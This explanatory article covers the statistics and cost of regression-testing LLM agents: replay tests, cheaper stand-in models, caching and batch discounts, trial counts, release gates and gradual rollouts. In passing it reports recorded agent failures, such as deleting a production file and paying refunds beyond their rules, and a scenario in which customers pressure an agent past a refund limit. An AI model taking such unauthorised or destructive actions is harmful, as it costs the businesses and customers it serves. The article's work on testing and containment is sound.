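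Chawla and Koul tested the testing tool on six recorded failures, including a refund whose amount came from the order number and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the fixed code and a harmless edit. A simpler test that replaced every model and tool call with its recorded output could not distinguish the faulty code from the other two versions, because it never ran the agent's changed tool and kept returning the old unsafe result.

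They also made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant, to see whether the tests would catch them. The tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Another 110 could not affect the outcome for the recorded input, and the remaining 31 changed only details that the tests do not check. But each recording covers only one input, so a change that breaks the tool for a different customer could still pass.

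A full set of six tests took 3.6 milliseconds, fast enough to run on every code change. But the tests used small three-step agents with simulated model responses, and the researchers wrote the failures, fixes and tests together. In the main experiment, the final model call ran live. A team using a real model would have to pay for that call or write its test so that the run can end before it.

Replay can't measure the effect of a new prompt or model. A recorded response is one sample from the old model with the old prompt, so it contains no information about how likely each response is after the change. If the replay tool returns the old response anyway, the test will pass or fail as it would have without the change. If it calls the new model instead, it gets a new sample at the normal price. The agent may then make a tool call that has no recorded result, and from then on its tools have to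 run live too.

A team can test a single decision more cheaply. It could replay the first seven steps of a conversation that the old version of the support agent conducted, insert the new prompt and sample only the eighth step, where the agent decides on the refund. On Fable 5.2, 100 samples would cost about $0.85 with caching, compared with $14 for 100 full runs. This test can reveal a broken refund rule, but not whether the new version would have reached the same point in the conversation.

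### Testing on a smaller model

Running most of the trials on a cheaper model also lowers the price. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Haiku 5.5 costs an eightieth as much as Fable 5.2 for short prompts. If a prompt change hurts both models equally, runs on the cheaper one could reveal the problem for much less money.

Bhardwaj estimates the share of the original cost that remains as:

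1 − ρ² + ρ² × (price of the small model / price of the large model)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' behavior. With a price ratio of one tenth, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the cost to 42% of the original, a 2.4-fold saving, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 27%, a 3.7-fold saving. With GPT-6 Sol's price ratio of one fifth and a correlation of 0.8, the saving would be about twofold. Even if the stand-in were free, the saving at that correlation would be only 2.8-fold.

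However, Bhardwaj defines ρ as the correlation between the models' fingerprints, which describe behavior such as tool use and the number of steps. Two models can look up an order in the same way and still differ in how often they approve a refund they shouldn't. For a release test, a team would need evidence that changes in one model's pass rate predict changes in the other's. This would require running many past changes on both models, including some that caused real regressions.

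The formula's derivation also wrongly treats each run of the small model as a fraction ρ² of a run of the large one. With a correlation of 0.8 and a price ratio of one tenth, that assumption makes it cheapest never to run the large model. Thousands of runs of Haiku 5.5 would measure its own pass rate very precisely, but they would not reduce the run-to-run noise in Fable 5.2's results, because each model's random variation is separate even in the same scenario.

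Running the tests on a small model first can catch basic faults, such as a tool description that no longer matches the tool, before the expensive runs begin. A pass on the small model should not replace testing the model that customers will use, and AgentAssay's experiments did not measure how well one model can stand in for another.

### Batch discounts and shared caches

Providers charge less for work that can wait. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* advertises a 50% discount for batch processing, where customers submit many requests together and collect the answers later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same discount for batches and for its flex service, which handles requests individually but may be slower. The discount can be combined with caching. An Anthropic rate card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists cache reads and writes at half price in batches, and OpenAI also halves these prices for GPT-6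 Astra in both batch and flex.

Batching works well for grading finished traces, since each grade takes a single request. It would cut the cost of having Fable 5.2 grade the 40-step coding run from $0.76 to $0.38. Batching works badly for running the agent, because the agent needs the answer to one step before it can send the next. A 40-step run therefore takes 40 batches in a row, although many runs can share each batch.

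Waiting can also undo the savings from caching. If the cache expires between steps, the 40-step run on Fable 5.2 costs at least $8.24 at batch prices, four times the $2.05 it costs at full price with caching. A one-hour cache would bring the batch price down to about $1.29, assuming Fable 5.2 has the same discounts as its predecessor. But every batch would have to come back within the hour, and even then the run could take more than a day and a half.

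Flex suits an agent better, because the harness can send each request as soon as the previous answer arrives. With caching, the 40-step run on GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1.99 instead of $3.97. The team would have to make sure slower answers don't cause timeouts, which the test would count as agent failures.

Runs can also share a cache. Every run starts with the same instructions and tool descriptions, so the first run can write them to the cache and later runs can read them. If the whole starting prompt is already in the cache, the cost of the support agent's run on Fable 5.2 falls by about a third, from 14.2 to 9.3 cents. The coding agent saves about 10 cents per run, but that is only 5% of its cost, because most of its text comes from later steps that differ between runs.

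Prompt caching doesn't make the trials less independent, because the provider reuses only its processing of the prompt and the model still samples a new answer in every run. To get the saving, the team has to put the shared text at the start of the prompt and run the trials close together, before the cache expires. It should also let one run write the cache before starting the others in parallel.

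### What the savings multiply to

AgentAssay promises a 5- to 20-fold reduction by multiplying five savings. Multiplication is correct if each method reduces a different part of the bill and leaves the guarantee unchanged. The first condition roughly holds, but the second does not:

| Method | Share of cost left, according to Bhardwaj | Problem for a test of pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 40–80% | They detect changes in behavior, which may be harmless |
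| Adaptive number of trials | 15–60% for stable agents | Stable behavior doesn't mean a stable pass rate |
| Stored traces | 20–50% | The candidate never runs on the scenarios removed |
| Stand-in model | 25–60% | The result describes a different model |
| Warm start | 60–90% | Good results from the old version help a worse one pass |

Bhardwaj's stated range of 5% to 20% of the cost also doesn't match the paper's own calculations. Multiplying typical values from the table leaves 2.3% of the cost, a 43-fold saving, which is outside that range. Multiplying the most cautious values leaves 13%, about an eightfold saving.

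His worked example goes further, cutting the cost of checking a 50-scenario support agent 68-fold, from $750 to $11.10. It moves 35 scenarios to stored traces, so the new version never attempts them. It runs each of the other 15 scenarios 4 times with the real agent and 14 times with a cheaper model. Bhardwaj says that this keeps false alarms at 5% and power at 90%. But with four runs per scenario, a gate that blocks after two failures would catch a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% only about 18% of the time, with a false-alarm rate just above 5%. Even if the 14 runs of the cheaper model were as informative as real ones, a gate with a false-alarm rate under 5% would catch that fall only about 28% of the time.

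A more realistic calculation starts with the sequential test of 50 scenarios against a fixed 90% requirement, which takes about 3,100 runs instead of 10,400 if nothing has changed. Shared caching then lowers the price of each run. At Fable 5.2's prices, the check would cost:

| Method | Support agent | 40-step coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | $1,480 | $21,400 |
| Sequential test | $440 | $6,400 |
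| Sequential test and shared caching | $290 | $6,100 |
| Total saving | 5.1-fold | 3.5-fold |

If the agent's model were available at half price without losing the cache, the cost would fall to about $145 for the support agent and $3,000 for the coding agent, for total savings of tenfold and sevenfold. These savings are within AgentAssay's range, but they come from a sequential test and lower token prices, which are not among its five factors. They also depend on comparing the cost with that of a fixed plan for 50 separate tests. For a single scenario, the same three savings multiply to about sixfold for the support agent and fourfold for the coding agent.

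For the agent that costs $12 per run, half-price processing would cut the cost of the sequential check from $37,000 to $18,600. Sharing the starting prompt would save very little more, because these runs are long and nearly all their cost comes after that prompt.

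## What can a budget that fits the pipeline detect?

A few trials per scenario are enough to catch a scenario that has stopped working, but not one whose pass rate has dropped by 10 percentage points. Even with the savings described above, most teams with an expensive agent can't afford hundreds of trials of every scenario on every change, so a routine check has to use roughly 3 to 30 per scenario.

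### What a handful of trials can show

The simplest gate runs each scenario five times and blocks the release if any trial fails. A scenario that still passes 90% of the time has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of blocking the release. If its pass rate has fallen to 80%, that chance is 67%, only 1.6 times as high. If one release candidate in 20 has such a fall, about 8% of the candidates this scenario blocks will have one.

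With 50 such scenarios, the gate needs 250 passes in a row. Even if an unchanged agent passes every scenario 99% of the time, the gate blocks 92% of releases. For the gate to block only 5%, the agent could fail no more than about once in 4,900 runs.

Pass^k is the probability that all k trials succeed. An agent that passes 75% of its trials has a pass^3 of 42%, and Anthropic considers the measure especially useful for customer-facing agents, which have to work every time. Jarmak prefers an all-must-pass rule for unsupervised work, with k based on the harm one failure would cause, the variation in a pilot and the budget. As a release gate, however, the rule also blocks candidates for flaws the baseline already had. It works best for a small suite of very reliable scenarios. With ten scenarios, three trials of each and a 99.9% pass rate per trial, it blocks an unchanged agent about 3% of the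 time.

A gate can instead allow a few failures. The table compares the two rules for one scenario that should pass 90% of the time. The last four columns use the lowest cutoff that keeps false alarms below 5%. All figures are exact binomial probabilities.

| Trials | All must pass: blocks an unchanged agent | All must pass: catches a fall to 80% | Failures needed to block at under 5% false alarms | Catches a fall to 80% | Catches a fall to 70% | Catches a fall to 50% |
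|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 2 | 10% | 22% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 3 | 6% | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% | 4 | 12% | 35% | 83% |
| 30 | 96% | 99.9% | 7 | 39% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

Five trials catch fewer regressions than three trials here because the cutoff must be a whole number of failures. Blocking a release after two failures in five would raise the false-alarm rate to 8%, so the cutoff has to be three failures, which lowers the rate to 0.9%.

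Comparing two small samples is even harder. Bhardwaj suggests two tests for regressions, one of which is Fisher's exact test. If the baseline passed all five of its trials, the candidate would have to fail at least four of its five for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under that test.

### Is a limit of 30 trials enough?

For ordinary release pipelines, Bhardwaj recommends Wald's sequential test with a limit of 30 trials per scenario. He says this gives adequate power to detect falls of 15 points or more with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

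A fixed test with 30 trials has 65% power to detect a fall in success rate from 90% to 75% against a fixed requirement, if a release is blocked only at seven or more failures to keep false alarms below 5%. The normal approximation gives about 78%. Against a baseline also measured with 30 trials, the power is only about 47%. Reaching 90% power would take about 49 trials against the fixed requirement, or 106 trials of each version against a measured baseline.

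Wald's test doesn't solve this, because for a 15-point fall it needs an average of 26 to 28 trials. A limit of 30 therefore cuts off many tests before they reach a verdict. These are the exact results for a test of 90% against 75%:

| True pass rate | Passes within 30 trials | Blocked within 30 trials | No verdict after 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.8% | Almost never | 0.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 2% | 39% |
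| 75% | 6% | 58% | 37% |

In a suite of 50 scenarios with true pass rates of 90%, each check would leave about 19 scenarios without a verdict, and Bhardwaj's gate sends such results to a person. There would also be a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. The limit works much better for an agent that passes 99% of the time, because its test usually finishes after 13 trials. But the drop to be detected is then from 99% to 75%, and the test still misses more than 40% of drops that large.

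### What teams do instead

There seems to be no good public figure for how many teams repeat their agent tests, or how many trials they run per case. Surveys and studies of public code show how teams judge their agents and what their tests cover, but trial counts appear mostly in engineers' advice.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Among 31 respondents with deployed or pilot agents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's work, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test cases with expected results and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which send users at random to one of two versions and compare the outcomes.

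Most of the interviewed teams have no test cases to run repeatedly, so the number of trials is not yet the obstacle for them. Some had spent months collecting and labeling data for a test set, and others had to customize the agent so much for each client that a standard set was impractical. These percentages are only a rough guide to the industry, because the researchers found some of the teams through their own contacts and practice may have changed since 2025.

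Teams also limit the damage an agent can do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% mainly served the company's own employees. Several interviewed teams gave the agent read-only access or checked its changes in an isolated environment first.

Public code shows a similar pattern. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. In 156 of them, the agent could send data or trigger actions outside the project, and 143 of those had some form of approval or authorization control. The tests mostly covered basic functions and rarely covered hostile inputs or failures that arise over several tool calls. The study doesn't cover private test suites, and finding a control doesn't prove that it works. Huo and colleagues cite another study of open-source agents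 in which only 7–8% of tests targeted qualities such as security, performance or resilience. They also note that practitioners choose acceptable failure rates case by case because there is no accepted standard.

AI companies describe building up their tests gradually. Anthropic, for example, first improved its coding agent, Claude Code, using feedback from employees and outside users. It later added automated tests for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, then for broader ones such as overly complicated code. It combines these tests with production monitoring, A/B tests and user research.

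Several companies also publish advice, which is weaker evidence of what teams actually do:

- Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, advise against blocking code changes because of a single noisy run. They would run tests in batches and follow the overall pass rate over time.
- Red Hat, a software company, recommends eight runs of each query in its article *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026). It would run ordinary unit tests on every code change, but test the live agent only at night because of the time and cost.
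- Course material from Anthropic recommends running the suite on a schedule and after any change to the files that steer a coding agent. A person reviews any change that lowers the pass rate before it goes in.

Red Hat's example requires the agent to choose the right tool in at least 85% of the eight runs, which means at least seven. An agent that does so 90% of the time would fail this test 19% of the time, and one that has fallen to 80% would fail it 50% of the time. Red Hat considers a threshold too strict if it causes false failures more than about 5% of the time. To stay within that limit here, the agent's true success rate on a query must be about 95%. Red Hat's sample settings for a support agent use eight runs and a 90% threshold. For a single query, all eight runs must then succeed, because seven of eight is only 87.5%.

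### A plan with three levels

A team can run a small check on every change, a larger one each night and a full one before a major release. Bhardwaj also recommends a cheap check for the pipeline and a more powerful one for releases, but his cheap check uses the fingerprints and stand-in models that weaken the guarantee. The plan below uses only real runs. It assumes 50 scenarios with a 90% pass rate, a cost of $1.50 per run and stored results for the baseline.

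| When | Runs | Cost | What it catches | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 3 trials of 10 scenarios (30 runs) | $45 | A tested scenario that always fails, or a 20-point fall in the average | Most smaller falls, and anything in the other 40 scenarios |
| Every night | 215 runs across all 50 scenarios | $323 | A 10-point fall in the average | A fall in one or two scenarios |
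| Before a major release | 215 trials of all 50 scenarios (10,750 runs) | $16,125 | A 10-point fall in any scenario | Falls of a few points, and requests unlike any scenario |

For the check on every change, a reasonable rule is to block the change if at least 7 of the 30 runs fail, or if any scenario fails all three of its runs. This blocks an unchanged agent about 3% of the time. It always catches a tested scenario that has stopped working completely. It catches a fall in the average pass rate from 90% to 70% about 84% of the time, and a fall from 90% to 80% about 41% of the time. If only one of the ten scenarios falls from 90% to 40%, the rule catches it about 29% of the time.

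Jarmak suggests starting with five to ten tasks from work the team has already completed, so ten scenarios is a realistic number for this check. The team should include the scenarios where a complete failure would do the most harm. A team that makes ten changes a day would still get about one false alarm every three days.

If the small check misses a 10-point fall in the average, the nightly check has a 90% chance of finding it. A team that ships each change immediately would usually expose customers to the problem for less than a day. The nightly check has about a 47% chance of detecting a 5-point fall on any one night, so it would probably find the fall within a week. It also raises a false alarm about once every 20 nights.

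A problem in a single scenario can last much longer. If one scenario falls from 90% to 40%, the average drops by only a point and the nightly test will probably miss it. But each night's 215 runs include four or five trials of every scenario, and a team that keeps each scenario's results can combine them across nights. After about six nights it will have the 1,300 runs it needs to find any scenario that has fallen that far, at no extra cost. This works only if the agent stays much the same during those nights. A 10-point fall in one scenario would take about 111 nights to find this way, so customers could have the problem until the next major release, or for three months if major releases are that far apart.

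The full check has 90% power for each scenario, but without a correction for 50 tests, it also produces an average of 2.5 false alarms. The team can retest only the flagged scenarios, with 215 fresh trials of both versions, and block the release if a scenario fails again. For an unchanged agent, this adds about $1,600 on average and lowers the chance of a false block from 92% to about 12%. The power to detect a 10-point fall in any one scenario drops to 81%, compared with 44% for a Bonferroni correction with the same 215 trials.

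The whole plan costs about $27,600 in a month with one major release and five changes on each of 21 working days. The full check accounts for more than half of that. A team that can't afford the full check could run it on only its most important scenarios, which would cost $3,225 for ten.

Running a test suite more times doesn't help if none of its tests trigger the problem. In spring 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse for some users: a new default for reasoning effort, a caching bug and an instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, employees were using different builds from customers, the caching bug appeared only in old sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

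If that 3% meant a fall in pass rate from 90% to 87%, a pooled test would need about 1,930 runs per version to detect it reliably. At $1.50 per run, testing the new version would cost about $2,900. The nightly check in the plan above would detect such a fall only about 25% of the time. Even the larger test would have missed the caching bug if every trial began with a new session.

### Letting customers' requests supply the trials

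In a gradual rollout, the company first sends a small share of real requests to the candidate and increases the share if the results are good. Statistically, this is another form of repeated testing. Customers' requests take the place of test runs, and the company would have paid to serve those requests anyway.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and the company sends a random 5% of them to the candidate. The old version handles the other 95%, which provides a large, up-to-date baseline. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with 90% power then takes about 141 requests to the candidate, or just under three days. During that time, the worse version causes about 14 extra failures, compared with about 280 if the company had released it to everyone.

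Teams with busy products can detect much smaller changes this way. Detecting a 1-point fall from 90% takes about 16,000 test runs of the candidate, which would cost $24,000 at $1.50 each. A product with 100,000 requests a day that sends 10% of them to the candidate collects enough data in a day. But in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 43% of the deployed agents served only hundreds of users. If an agent gets 300 requests a day and 5% of them go to the candidate, detecting even a 10-point fall would take more than nine days.

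Bhardwaj objects that monitoring finds regressions only after they have affected users, and that its alarm thresholds usually have no statistical basis. A gradual rollout also exposes users to regressions, although far fewer of them are affected. Its thresholds can have a statistical basis, because a team that assigns requests at random can use the same formulas and error rates as in a test. If the team checks the results every day, it needs a sequential test.

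Judging the outcomes is often harder than collecting them. Unlike a test scenario, a real request usually has no rule for judging the result. A customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose mistakes became apparent only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. If a person paid $30 an hour has to spend five minutes reading each conversation, judging 215 conversations from each of the two versions costs $1,075. Running 430 tests that software can judge would cost $645.

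A language model can do some of this work. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, the teams that used one as a judge also had people review some of the results. In two cases, experts reviewed the conversations that the model judged with low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

Complaints are cheaper to collect, but they are noisy. The three Claude Code changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic had trouble telling the early reports from the usual variation in feedback. It reverted the instruction to be less wordy four days after adding it. InfoQ reports that the company has since promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods, as well as broader tests for each change to the instructions.

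A rollout can also end before a rare problem appears. If one customer in 2,000 pressures the support agent for a refund above $100, a candidate that receives 50 requests a day will get such a request about once every 40 days. The three-day rollout would probably include none. Waiting for more data isn't acceptable for dangerous actions, because one failure may cause serious harm.

The team therefore has to test these cases before any customer uses the new version. Showing a 99% pass rate on the refund-limit scenario takes 299 runs without a failure, which cost about $450 at $1.50 per run. Ordinary code can also enforce the limit, so the agent can't pay out more than $100 without a person's approval.

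Huo and colleagues recommend preparing a rollback before deployment, and linking each user report to the trace of the run that caused it. The team can then turn the failure into a new scenario, as Anthropic's course material advises for every production incident. Jarmak warns against quietly replacing old scenarios with new ones, because scores from different releases would no longer be comparable. She suggests running the old and new suites side by side for a while and then measuring a new baseline.
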